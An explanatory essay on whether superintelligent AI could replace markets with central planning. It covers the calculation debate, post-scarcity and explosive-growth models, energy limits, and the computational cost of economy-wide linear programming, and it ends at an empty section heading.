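# Post-singularity economic systems: could superintelligent AI replace markets with a planetary plan, and can such forecasts be tested?

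## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

A market economy allocates labour, materials, energy, land and machines through buying and selling. Some economists, technologists and business people think artificial intelligence could do this by planning instead. In the largest version, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would plan for the whole planet, and trade between independent owners would become marginal. The idea combines economists' debate about central planning, which dates back to 1920, with mathematicians' speculation about machines that design better machines, which developed separately.

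### Markets, prices and plans

Economists use the term resource allocation for the underlying task of deciding which resources go to which uses and people. *AI and the Economy* (2026), an overview of AI's effects on production, work and welfare, gives the usual reason for it. People want more than there is, so every society needs some way to choose among competing uses.

For example, a region's cows give a limited number of litres of milk a day. People can drink the milk, or dairies can make it into cheese, butter or powder, but the same litre can't be used for both. That choice depends on others, such as how much land to sow with cattle feed and how much with wheat.

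In a market, independent owners make these choices by trading at prices they agree on. Suppose milk costs 60 cents a litre. A cheesemaker uses ten litres to make a kilo of cheese, which she sells for 12 dollars. Her other costs are 4 dollars a kilo, so she can pay up to 80 cents a litre for milk without losing money. Then a drought cuts the supply, and buyers bid the price up to 90 cents. She stops making cheese, families willing to pay 90 cents keep drinking milk, and farmers in wetter districts find it profitable to buy extra feed to produce more. The higher price moves milk to the uses that buyers value most, even if the cheesemaker doesn't know about the drought. Value here is measured by what buyers are willing and able to pay, so a rich household can outbid a poor one that needs the milk more.

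Central planning replaces the trading with one authority's instructions. The planner has to find out about the drought, decide whose milk to cut, and send every dairy and shop its quota. This requires the cheesemaker's figures and similar figures for everyone else who uses milk. Because changing one quota upsets others, the planner then has to work out the consequences for feed, trucks, fridges and wages. The planner also needs an objective function, the quantity the plan should make as large as possible, to decide whether to cut cheese or powder. Much of planning's appeal is that this objective can rank children above cats even when the parents have no money, which a market would not do.

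### The singularity

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human being. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most writers now call such a machine a "superintelligence".

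The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and popularised the term "singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which change becomes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. Vinge described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He counted AI as one of several routes to it, alongside computer networks, closer links between people and machines, and biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

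Neither man proposed an economic system in these passages, and what they wrote fits poorly with the idea of a planetary plan. A planetary planner has to serve the people it plans for, but Vinge denied that a superintelligent machine would be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A forecast of a planned economy after the singularity also models a period in which, by Vinge's definition, models fail.

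People in the AI industry now use the word "singularity" more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world was already in it. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from a Dutch pension investor, mentions AI systems building entire websites, reviewing contracts and solving mathematical problems that had stumped researchers for decades. None of these systems runs an economy, and people on both sides of the argument write about an AI planner as something in the future.

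### Feasible, better, or on its way?

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that AI could plan the world economy, that this would work better than markets, and that it will happen.

Soviet planners issued plans for decades and factories more or less worked to them, so a planned economy of some kind is possible. Economists dispute whether a plan could supply people roughly as well as markets do. An AI could achieve this only if it had the necessary information and could compute a workable plan before conditions changed, and if people carried the plan out. A planetary plan would also require authority over every country's resources.

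To show that the plan would be better, its advocates need all of that and a measure of what counts as better. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, socialists of the interwar years had an argument that would avoid this work. They said planning cannot do worse than the market, because planners can at least copy the market's result and are free to improve on it. The argument fails if collecting the data takes effort, invades people's privacy or weakens their incentive to invent things, because the copy then starts out worse than the market. A fair comparison would also include markets in which firms use the same AI, which may work better than today's.

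For a planetary plan to come about, somebody must have the power and a reason to install it, but the plan need not be better than markets. APG describes a hypothetical route that nobody would choose on its merits, in which a single AI company comes to control much of production and information and works closely with government, and the economy drifts into central direction. A better system might also never be adopted, because owners, voters and states refuse to hand over what they control.

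### A century of argument

The dispute over feasibility is by far the oldest. Parson (2020), in *Max*, traces it to Bavaria just after the First World War, where Otto Neurath had advocated and partly set up a planning system. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises responded in a 1920 essay, which he worked into a book two years later. His response started the calculation debate, which is about whether an economy without markets for capital goods can allocate resources rationally.

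Mises argued that if the state owns all capital goods (the machines, buildings and materials used to make other things), nobody trades them, so they have no prices. Without prices, a planner can count vats, cows and hours of labour but has no common unit in which to compare them. The planner therefore cannot work out whether building a second dairy or a better road to the first would use up less of what people want.

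Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s. Lange agreed that a planner needs prices but argued that they don't have to come from trade, because the planner could use shadow prices. The shadow price of milk is how much the best achievable result would improve if there were one more litre of it, and it exists whether or not anyone sells milk.

Lange also proposed a practical way to find such prices by trial and error. A planning board announces a price for every capital good. Managers of state firms take the prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until the last unit costs as much to make as it brings in. The board then checks stocks and adjusts prices. If dairies order more vats than the workshops can deliver, it raises the price of vats; if unsold vats pile up, it lowers the price. It continues until orders and deliveries match for every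 good. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* explains that this method was modelled on an imaginary auctioneer in Léon Walras's theory, who calls out prices until every market clears. Lange left jobs and consumer goods to ordinary markets, which in Parson's judgement made his scheme an odd and under-specified hybrid. Critics on the left found it not socialist enough, and critics on the right complained that it assumed firms would obey and ignored what managers stood to gain.

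In 1945, Friedrich Hayek shifted the case against planning to the problem of knowledge, arguing that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people. Lange's last contribution to the debate was published in 1967, after his death. "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer", he wrote, as quoted by Conversable Economist, and the solution would arrive in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age.

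This later proposal requires more information than the earlier one. A board that works by trial and error only has to notice shortages and unsold stock, but a computer needs equations describing what every dairy would produce and every household would buy at any set of prices. Lange boasted about how fast a computer could solve the equations, while Hayek's objection, at least as his followers read it, was about where the equations would come from. Parson considers the debate of those years unresolvable because each side relied on guesses about future technology. The failure of Soviet planning then made the question look uninteresting.

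Parson names three developments that reopened the question of whether planning could replace markets. Machine learning and computer hardware advanced together. Firms and researchers gathered vast amounts of data, which they can use to predict tastes and attitudes they cannot observe directly. And large companies began to run much of their internal business by algorithm, a form of planning inside the market economy.

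In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, forecast that the planned economy would become "increasingly big" over the next three decades, since data might enable people to find the market's invisible hand. He distinguished this from Soviet planning, and his remark started an argument in China. Exactly what he expected is unclear, because he thought big data would both make the market smarter and lead to a planned economy. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela discuss the remark in a 2023 article on what they call technosocialism, which Conversable Economist summarises. They see technosocialism as the old scheme of Lange and Lerner, and their main objection to both is that assuming perfect knowledge and unchanging conditions assumes the problem away.

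In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the *Financial Times*'s commentator on European economics, brought the debate back to a wide readership. He wrote that nearly everyone expects AI to bring more of the same capitalism, and that this may be a failure of imagination, since AI could instead serve the planned economy that socialists of the last century dreamed of. INDEP, an international network that promotes democratic planning, presented the column as an argument that AI makes a socialist economy possible in its notice *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). In the opening paragraphs, which the notice reprints, Sandbu is more guarded, writing that AI "might" herald such an economy if it fulfils even a part of its promise.

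Critics replied quickly. Streetwise Professor, the rudest of them, singles out Sandbu's bolder claim that AI would go beyond price information altogether by predicting who wants, needs or can produce what. The reply makes a good objection. Sandbu's AI would learn about preferences and technology partly by collecting the prices of countless transactions, but once the AI allocates everything, those transactions no longer take place and it loses that source of data. APG objects that markets also create new information. Nobody was asking for an iPhone in 2006, and the demand for it became visible only after Apple had taken the risk of making one.

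Both objections are much stronger against a planner that abolishes trade than against one that lets trade continue and corrects the results. The most careful account of an AI-run economy ends with roughly the second kind of planner.

### Max, and a planner beyond Max

Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumes that his AI planner, Max, has unlimited computing power. His other assumptions are conservative. People still choose what to consume, so Max controls only production. Goods are still scarce, so consumers have budgets and face prices. People still work, and firms still exist. But he does not assume that Max has the data it needs, and he calls data the "weakest and most troublesome link" in the construction. He then considers three designs.

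"Quantity Max" is the old central planner with a perfect computer. It schedules a dairy's milk deliveries and sets its cheese quota so that the sums always balance. But managers know things about their plants that Max does not, and they can cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their staff where Max cannot see. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and more computing power does not remove it.

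"Price Max" sets all prices and leaves the managers to run their firms, much as Lange proposed. Managers who keep a decent share of the profit have reason to cut waste and improve the cheese, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. To set the right prices, however, Max must either collect the data that trading would have revealed or find good substitutes for them. Parson asks why Max should do this when it could let people trade and observe the resulting prices.

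So he arrives at "Pigovian Max", named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm third parties. Buyer and seller agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy at the point of sale to account for effects on everyone else. For example, Max might tax milk for the methane cows emit and subsidize vaccines. Max would also counteract dominant firms' power to raise prices. Under further assumptions, it could even raise revenue without discouraging any trade, by taxing away only as much of each side's gain as that side would give up and still trade.

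Parson thinks Pigovian Max is the most promising of the three designs. Although he assumes a machine that can compute anything, the result is a market economy with a very elaborate tax system, which is far from a planetary plan. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* groups Max with other recent schemes, including a network of data hubs and self-learning schedulers by the computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis, and criticizes them all for ignoring what property, prices and profit do. This criticism fits Quantity Max well enough, but it mostly doesn't apply to Pigovian Max, which takes its starting prices from the market and lets firms keep their profits.

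Parson uses the thought experiment to ask whether Max could do better than markets, and he makes no forecast. He leaves open how Max would maintain variety and innovation, and who would define the social welfare it pursues. He also says that Max need not be a superintelligence, so if he is right, the best-developed case for an AI-run economy does not depend on the singularity.

Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, argues directly for a superintelligence that allocates resources centrally, though he also allows for many cooperating systems and some small-scale capitalism. The document mainly sets out a design for AI systems modelled on human memory, and Reser has added essays to it since he first posted it in April 2022, so the economic argument may be more recent than that. He also predicts that rival companies will each build up their own store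 of machine-made knowledge and keep much of it from the others, which would leave a central allocator short of information. He wants humans to keep setting the aims, so his superintelligence would still need someone to give it an objective.

It is not obvious how much a superintelligence would add to Max, which already has all the computing power it could use. Greater intelligence would help where it led to better facts, more honest reports or a wiser choice of aim, and faster thinking does not guarantee any of these. A superintelligent planet-wide plan that outdoes markets therefore depends on several assumptions, which can fail separately:

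- Something is still scarce. If everyone could simply take what they wanted, a plan would have nothing to allocate.
- A computer can work out a plan for the whole economy, in enough detail and in time to be of use.
- The planner can obtain the knowledge that people hold locally, including tacit knowledge, the know-how that they can use but cannot fully put into words or data.
- People and firms report truthfully to the planner and do what the plan requires, and somebody still has a reason to try new things.
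- There is an aim for the plan to pursue, and someone with the standing to choose it.
- One planner holds authority over the planet's resources, with no rival AI systems, firms or states outside its control.
- For the prediction alone, people living before a singularity can know enough about what comes after it to say which economic system will prevail.

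## Would there still be anything scarce to allocate?

If a region had more milk than its people could drink and its dairies could use, the shadow price of milk would be zero. Post-scarcity is a state in which most goods are this plentiful and need no rationing by price or by plan. If superintelligent AI brought that about, the argument over planning and markets would mostly cease to matter.

### The case for abundance

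The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known early case that scarcity could largely end in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and he imagined people working about fifteen hours a week. Incomes in rich countries have grown at least fourfold, but most people with jobs still work full time. One possible reason, which Keynes partly foresaw, is that people want to feel superior to their neighbours. He thought this wish might have no limit, unlike the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have.

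In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani goes further and expects inputs as well as goods to become abundant. In his forecast, machines do the work, each extra unit of solar power costs almost nothing, asteroids supply metals, and fermentation tanks replace cattle. He concludes that capitalism would no longer fit, because he thinks it depends on scarcity. If he is right about the inputs, most of the rest of his argument follows, so his claims about energy and materials are the ones that need testing.

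Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025 that AI would make money "irrelevant" and work "optional", according to Shibu's *Technology Will Make Money ‘Irrelevant’* (2025). Rogelberg (2025), in *work will be optional and money will be irrelevant*, reports his timeline as 10 to 20 years. By July 2026 he had settled on 2036, telling *The Economist* that machines would by then make more than humanity can consume, according to Arise TV's *Elon Musk Predicts Money Will Be Irrelevant In 2036*. He has also told people not to bother saving for retirement.

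Royle (2025) argues that machines will do the work, salaries will vanish, and cash will then have no purpose. The last step doesn't follow, because people use money not only to pay wages but also to decide who gets scarce things, such as a flat by the park. A thousand people without salaries may still want the same flat.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) replies to all three men that the gains would be enormous if AI could make everything at almost no cost, but AI will not create more land or natural resources. It could give everyone endless channels to watch and still leave physical goods scarce.

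### What more production cannot multiply

The total amount of land is less of a problem than location. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate that built-up areas take up about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Farms and forests occupy much of the rest, but there is room to build. However, even if robots built a hundred new cities, not everyone could live within ten minutes' walk of the same harbour.

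Factories can make more chips, but the supply at any given moment is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force of 165 million. The stock of hardware has grown since. However, better AI also increases the number of jobs each chip could do, so progress in software can make chips scarcer until production catches up.

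Time is harder to make abundant. AI could copy a good tutor a million times, but not an evening with a particular friend. Some tasks also take years however capable the AI is. For example, it probably takes ten years to find out whether a drug protects people for that long.

Positional goods, whose value lies in others not having them, would also stay scarce. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), comparing competition for such goods to a crowd where everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Suppose 1,000 families want one of the 100 houses on a quiet lake. If AI makes every family ten times richer, 900 of them still go without, and the houses cost roughly ten times as much. Building more houses would spoil the quiet. A planner could replace prices with a lottery, a waiting list or a rota, but would still have to allocate the scarce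 houses.

### Bottlenecks

A few scarce inputs could still matter, because abundance elsewhere may not make up for them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the economy as a set of tasks that need each other. Plenty of one is a poor replacement for another, just as extra bookkeeping can't replace the milk a dairy needs to make cheese.

A small formula of the type they use makes the point with numbers. Let half of the economy consist of thinking tasks, with output A, and the other half of physical tasks, with output B. Total output is

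Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B).

With A and B both at 1, Y is also 1. Raising A to 10 lifts Y only to 1.82, and raising it to 100 lifts Y to 1.98. If a superintelligence makes A unlimited, the term 0.5/A vanishes and Y equals 2B, which is 2. Unlimited improvement in half of the economy therefore only doubles output, and any further growth has to come from B.

The example understates the possible gains because it holds B at 1. Once machines do all the thinking, the people who did it can move to physical tasks. If that doubles B, output quadruples. The share of tasks that AI can't do matters even more. If it is a tenth instead of a half, output rises tenfold, or a hundredfold if all the freed workers and equipment move to those tasks. The bottleneck argument is therefore compatible with large increases in wealth, and Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold figure as evidence for very fast growth.

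Aghion and his co-authors are cautious because growth has not sped up since the Second World War, even though computers have become about a hundred billion times faster. Power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. As calculation gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever is still hard to produce. In one of their simulations, workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as the share of tasks that need them shrinks towards zero, because the remaining tasks are essential.

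Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to American data since 1950. They calculate that if machines had taken over no tasks beyond those they already did in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry did, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

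These dates are uncertain. The authors asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic, and they warn that the numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even the authors' fastest scenario has growth of only 13% in 2040, and expects at least 30%, mainly because of earlier automation.

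### The case for explosive growth

Explosive growth means world output growing at about 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that standard economic models imply this kind of growth once AI can stand in for workers. A richer economy can already build more machines, and with AI it could also build more workers.

If the economy doubles its machines and AI workers, output doubles with technology unchanged. But research effort also doubles, which eventually raises productivity by about a quarter on the American estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Output therefore rises to two and a half times its original level. The additional output can be invested in more machines and AI workers, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Scarce land or energy would weaken this loop, but on the same estimate, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling machines and AI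 workers by itself raises output by more than about 60%.

They also calculate how fast the economy could grow without any new ideas. If the computing power that replaces one worker costs about 15,000 dollars, an economy that invests a fifth of its output, as much as many Western countries have saved, could grow by 30% a year simply by adding AI workers and equipment. The result disappears if the computing power costs ten times as much, which is possible because estimates of the human brain's computing power are so uncertain. Falling hardware prices would help, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which matters if physical work is the bottleneck.

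Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They advise against much confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying growth models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

The two camps disagree about how soon AI will remove the last bottlenecks to growth, but they agree that the largest gains come late in that process. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI takes over a constant 1% of tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast towards the end, when the last bottlenecks are removed. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes only when the last bottlenecks are removed, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that the large gains have to wait until the vast majority are gone. If some essential task can never be automated, because of physics or because the law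 reserves it for people, the explosion in these models may never come.

### When computers can do everything

Even an economy with no human bottlenecks has to ration computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

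He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. In his model, computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. Output grows faster if some of the computers are used for research. If computing power grows by 20% a year and his parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find is 2, research raises output growth from 20% to 30% a year.

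Nothing like this has happened so far. According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or nearly 30% a year, while the world economy grew at perhaps a tenth of that rate. His result applies only once computers can do the bottleneck work, including the physical part, and he assumes they will be able to.

In the model, the price of computing power settles above zero because there is always more useful work for it to do. That price also sets the price of human work. If a machine that does a cheesemaker's job rents for 5 dollars an hour, nobody will pay her more than that. She can still find work, because hiring her frees the machine for something else. But her wage stops rising while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of income falls towards zero and the owners of computers receive nearly everything.

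Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn more than before AI, since they could set up a zone without it and work as they do today. This guarantee holds only if nothing else is scarce. If farmland and energy are also limited, people in the zone would have to outbid data centres for them. He thinks this would hurt workers only a little, because AI would also expand the supply of land and energy.

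The model's planner must also decide how many computers should do research for the future instead of making things now, and having more computers does not settle this. With the same 20% growth in computing power and future benefits discounted by 2% a year, Restrepo's formula assigns 31% of computing power to research under one common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If that value falls twice as steeply, the share is 16%. The machines and technology are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much the planner values making rich descendants richer still.

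Restrepo shows that somebody or something has to allocate computing power, but this doesn't favour a plan over a market. He assumes competitive markets that get the most output from the available resources, and an all-knowing planner with the same goal would choose the same allocation.

### How long could the energy last?

Computers and robots run on energy, so computing power cannot grow without bound on one planet. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. That leaves room for a 6,000-fold increase. If energy use grows in step with output at a rate g, the gap closes after ln(6,000)/ln(1 + g) years, which gives:

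- about 33 years at 30% growth
- about 294 years at 3% growth.

At that point people would be using all the sunlight, with nothing left over for crops or forests.

Better measurements would hardly change the first date. Erdil and Besiroglu use figures of 44,000 terawatts for sunlight and 40 terawatts for current energy use, which lowers the possible growth to a factor of about 1,100. At 30% growth, that brings the limit forward by only six years. They consider land the tighter limit, allowing roughly a hundredfold expansion, and conclude that neither limit would prevent explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less.

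The limit would also arrive with little warning. At 30% annual growth, people would be using only 7% of the sunlight ten years before they reached the limit, so energy might well seem abundant for most of the time leading up to it.

Efficiency gains help a slow-growing economy far more than a fast-growing one. If the energy needed for each unit of output falls by 2% a year, the limit moves from 294 years away to about 930 at 3% growth, but only from 33 to 36 at 30% growth. To hold energy use steady while output grows by 30% a year, the energy needed per unit would have to fall by 23% a year. That may be possible for a while in computing, but it is much harder for melting steel or lifting bricks, which take a minimum amount of energy whatever the machinery. The calculation ignores that output could still grow in value without growing in bulk, for instance through better medicines or films.

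Fusion reactors would not raise the limit on energy use much either, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Producing another 120,000 terawatts on the ground would double the heat the Earth must radiate and warm it by tens of degrees.

Moving industry into space would make much more energy available, since the Sun gives off about three billion times as much as the Earth absorbs. At 30% annual growth, however, that would allow only about another 83 years of expansion. Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits expansion. The volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and growth at any fixed percentage rate eventually overtakes that.

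An economy thousands of times larger than today's is physically possible, and it would count as plenty by any ordinary standard. But even in that economy, energy could not stay free while the uses for it kept multiplying.

### Which allocation problems shrink?

Allocation problems shrink most for goods that cost almost nothing to copy or that people can have enough of. Software, lessons and designs are already nearly free to copy. Once they exist, the only reason to ration them is to fund the next ones. Milk, clothes and common medicines could follow if robots and energy became cheap, because a person can drink only so much milk. A city could give such things away, as many now do with drinking water from public fountains, and people would rarely have to choose between cutting cheese and cutting milk powder in a drought.

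Energy, land and materials would still have rival uses. A field can hold cows or solar panels, and an extra terawatt can heat homes or train an AI. Greater wealth may ease these choices for a time, but someone would still have to make them.

Other problems would get harder, most clearly the allocation of computing power, because every job that AI learns to do increases demand for the same chips. People would also compete harder for good locations and positional goods as they had more money left to spend on them. And if most income goes to the owners of computers, people who own none would have little money to bid with. Restrepo mentions two remedies, a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource with widely shared returns. Either could leave markets in place, since people could spend the income in ordinary shops.

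## Could a computer work out a plan for the whole economy?

Suppose the planner knows every production recipe and every stock, people report honestly, and somebody has settled what each good is worth. These would be the hardest things for the planner to get, and once it has them, only arithmetic remains. Lange believed that a computer would finish it in less than a second, while Engelhardt (2013), in *Central Planning's Computation Problem*, estimated that even a simplified version would take 10.5 quintillion years. Much of the gap arises because people are timing different calculations.

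### Adding up the inputs

The easiest calculation is finding out what a plan uses up. The economist Wassily Leontief set out the standard method, which starts from an input-output table. The table lists how much of every good goes into making one unit of each other good. If A is the table, d is the list of goods that people want to end up with, and x is total production, then

x = Ax + d.

The term Ax is what the industries themselves consume along the way.

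Suppose people want 90 tonnes of steel and nothing else. Making a tonne of steel takes half a megawatt-hour of electricity, and producing a megawatt-hour wears out 0.2 tonnes of steel. The 90 tonnes need 45 megawatt-hours, which need 9 more tonnes of steel, which need another 4.5 megawatt-hours, and so on. The additions soon become tiny, and the totals come to 100 tonnes and 50 megawatt-hours. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) gives the general form, x = d + Ad + A²d + …, where d is what people want, A holds the inputs needed per unit of each good, and x is the total to produce. The sum converges if the spectral radius of A, the factor by which the rounds shrink or grow in the long run, is below 1. Otherwise the economy would use up its goods as fast as it made them.

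The equation leaves the planner nothing to decide. It allows only one production method for each good, and it gives the amount of steel required even if that much isn't available.

### Choosing the best plan

In the late 1930s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for choosing among plans when resources are limited. It finds the largest value of a weighted sum within a set of limits.

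For example, a workshop makes milk tanks. A large tank takes one hour of labour and two tonnes of steel, and a small one takes one hour and one tonne. The workshop has 100 hours and 150 tonnes. The plan counts a large tank as worth 5 and a small one as worth 3 (who sets these weights is a separate problem). With x large tanks and y small ones, the task is to

maximise 5x + 3y

subject to x + y ≤ 100 (labour) and 2x + y ≤ 150 (steel), with neither x nor y below zero.

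If the workshop makes only large tanks, which are worth more, it runs out of steel after 75, with 25 hours of labour unused, for a total of 375. If it makes only small tanks, it runs out of labour after 100, with 50 tonnes of steel left over, for a total of 300. The best plan uses up both resources. Solving x + y = 100 and 2x + y = 150 together gives x = 50 and y = 50, for a total of 250 + 150 = 400.

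If the workshop had one more hour of labour, the best plan would be 49 large tanks and 52 small ones, worth 401, so the shadow price of labour is 1. With one more tonne of steel instead, the best plan would be 51 large tanks and 49 small ones, worth 402, so the shadow price of steel is 2.

These prices can also be used to prove that no better plan exists. At 1 an hour and 2 a tonne, the inputs cost 5 for a large tank and 3 for a small one, the same values the plan assigns to the tanks. Any plan is therefore worth as much as the labour and steel it uses. The workshop has 100 hours of labour and 150 tonnes of steel, so no plan can be worth more than 100 × 1 + 150 × 2 = 400.

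These prices give hours and tonnes a common unit without any trade. A manager can use them to judge a small change without redoing the whole plan. For example, a stirring vat worth 6 that takes three hours of labour and two tonnes of steel would use resources worth 7, so the workshop shouldn't make it. But the prices hold only near the current plan. With more than 150 hours of labour, steel would be the only limit, and an extra hour would be worth nothing.

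An optimal plan thus generates its own prices, which answers Mises's objection that a planner would have no common unit. In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) argue against his present-day followers that nobody has to know beforehand which production methods are economical, because the computer can start from many technically possible ones and find out.

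Shadow prices also reflect scarcities that a count of labour misses. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, two of the best-known advocates of computerised planning, measure costs in hours of work. Their measure includes the labour of making steel, but it still understates the cost of the large tank if ore is scarce. The statistician Shalizi (2012) adds, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, that a plan can account for pollution in the same way. A cap on emissions is another limit, and its shadow price is the extra output that slightly more pollution would allow.

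### Splitting the work

A planner could compute a plan for the whole economy without storing every workshop's details in one computer. In 1960 George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a way to divide a large linear programme into a central problem and many local ones. The centre announces trial prices for the resources that everyone shares. Each production unit works out what it would make at those prices, within its own limits, and sends back a proposal stating the value of its output and how much of the shared resources it would use. The centre then finds the best mix of all the proposals so far and sends out the new shadow prices that result. The process ends when no unit can find a proposal that would improve the plan at the latest prices.

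Suppose two workshops share the labour and steel, one making large tanks and the other small ones, and each has room for 80. If labour and steel are both priced at 1, each workshop gains on every tank and proposes to make 80, which would take 240 tonnes of steel in total. If the price of steel rises to 3, neither wants to make any. At the correct steel price of 2, every tank costs exactly what it is worth, so the workshops have no reason to prefer making 80 to making none. The centre has to tell each one to make 50 tanks, five eighths of its proposal.

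So correct prices alone don't always produce the correct plan. Lange's managers would have the same problem. Under his rule, they expand output until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. But if the cost per unit stays the same, every level of output meets that condition at the correct prices, so the managers can't use the rule to decide how much to produce.

Splitting the planning problem works best when the parts share little. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to his critics, Shalizi (2012) notes that finding loosely connected parts is itself a hard computation. Firms and regions are obvious candidates, but they all draw on the same labour, fuel and transport, so the central problem could still be enormous.

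### A thousand years or eight hours?

Shalizi makes the most careful case that the whole problem is too big. The best guarantee he cites for linear programming is that the number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the work grows as n^3.5. A thousand times as many goods then takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher plan saves little, because the error enters only through its logarithm.

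Shalizi uses the economist Alec Nove's count of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983. In 2012, good software on a desktop could handle that many variables in a few minutes, which he generously cuts to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to list goods by place. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and the one second becomes a thousand years. Computing only the prices and letting firms do the rest wouldn't help, since no known method finds the prices faster than the full plan can be computed.

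The thousand-year estimate depends heavily on the computer used. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, put a desktop processor at about five billion operations a second and the fastest supercomputer of the time at about a billion billion, or 200 million times as many. If the desktop really takes three minutes for 12 million variables, the supercomputer would need about eight hours for 12 billion, assuming it could divide the work perfectly among its processors.

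That is a best case, because Shalizi doubts that such problems divide well. But his formula is pessimistic because it covers any linear programme, and he grants that real plans might have structure that makes them easier to solve.

### Mostly empty tables

Advocates of planning rely on the table being sparse. A table for a million goods has a trillion cells, but nearly all of them are zero if each good uses about a hundred others. Solving x = Ax + d by elimination, the schoolbook method of removing one unknown at a time, takes about (2/3)n³ steps if the computer treats every cell as full, or four years on that desktop. If the computer instead adds up round by round, as with the steel and electricity, and skips the zeros, each round takes about 200 million steps, so fifty rounds take two seconds.

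This agrees with *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020), which calls it trivial to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. Cockshott had proposed automatic balancing much earlier, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, and thought a program might balance production faster than a market or a planning office.

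Shalizi replies that methods of this kind only calculate the inputs needed for a plan that somebody has already chosen. The workshop can use them to work out how much steel 50 large and 50 small tanks need, but not whether 50 of each is the right mix. If resources were plentiful enough to satisfy every want, this calculation would be enough. Otherwise the planner has to repeat it many times while searching for what to make and how to make it. I find this reply convincing against the early method.

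Cockshott has since proposed a method for making that choice as well. According to Dapprich and Greenwood, its running time in his tests grew roughly as n log n, only slightly faster than the number of goods, n. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes, took time growing roughly as n³. Cockshott projects that a supercomputer could compute a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes.

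If that held up, it would answer most of Shalizi's argument. So far, researchers have calculated such plans only for test economies with few variables, which are far smaller than an economy with 200 million products. Dapprich's own model gives totals for whole sectors and leaves out particular firms and places. Including that kind of detail raised Shalizi's estimate of the computing time from a second to a thousand years.

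### The 10.5 quintillion years

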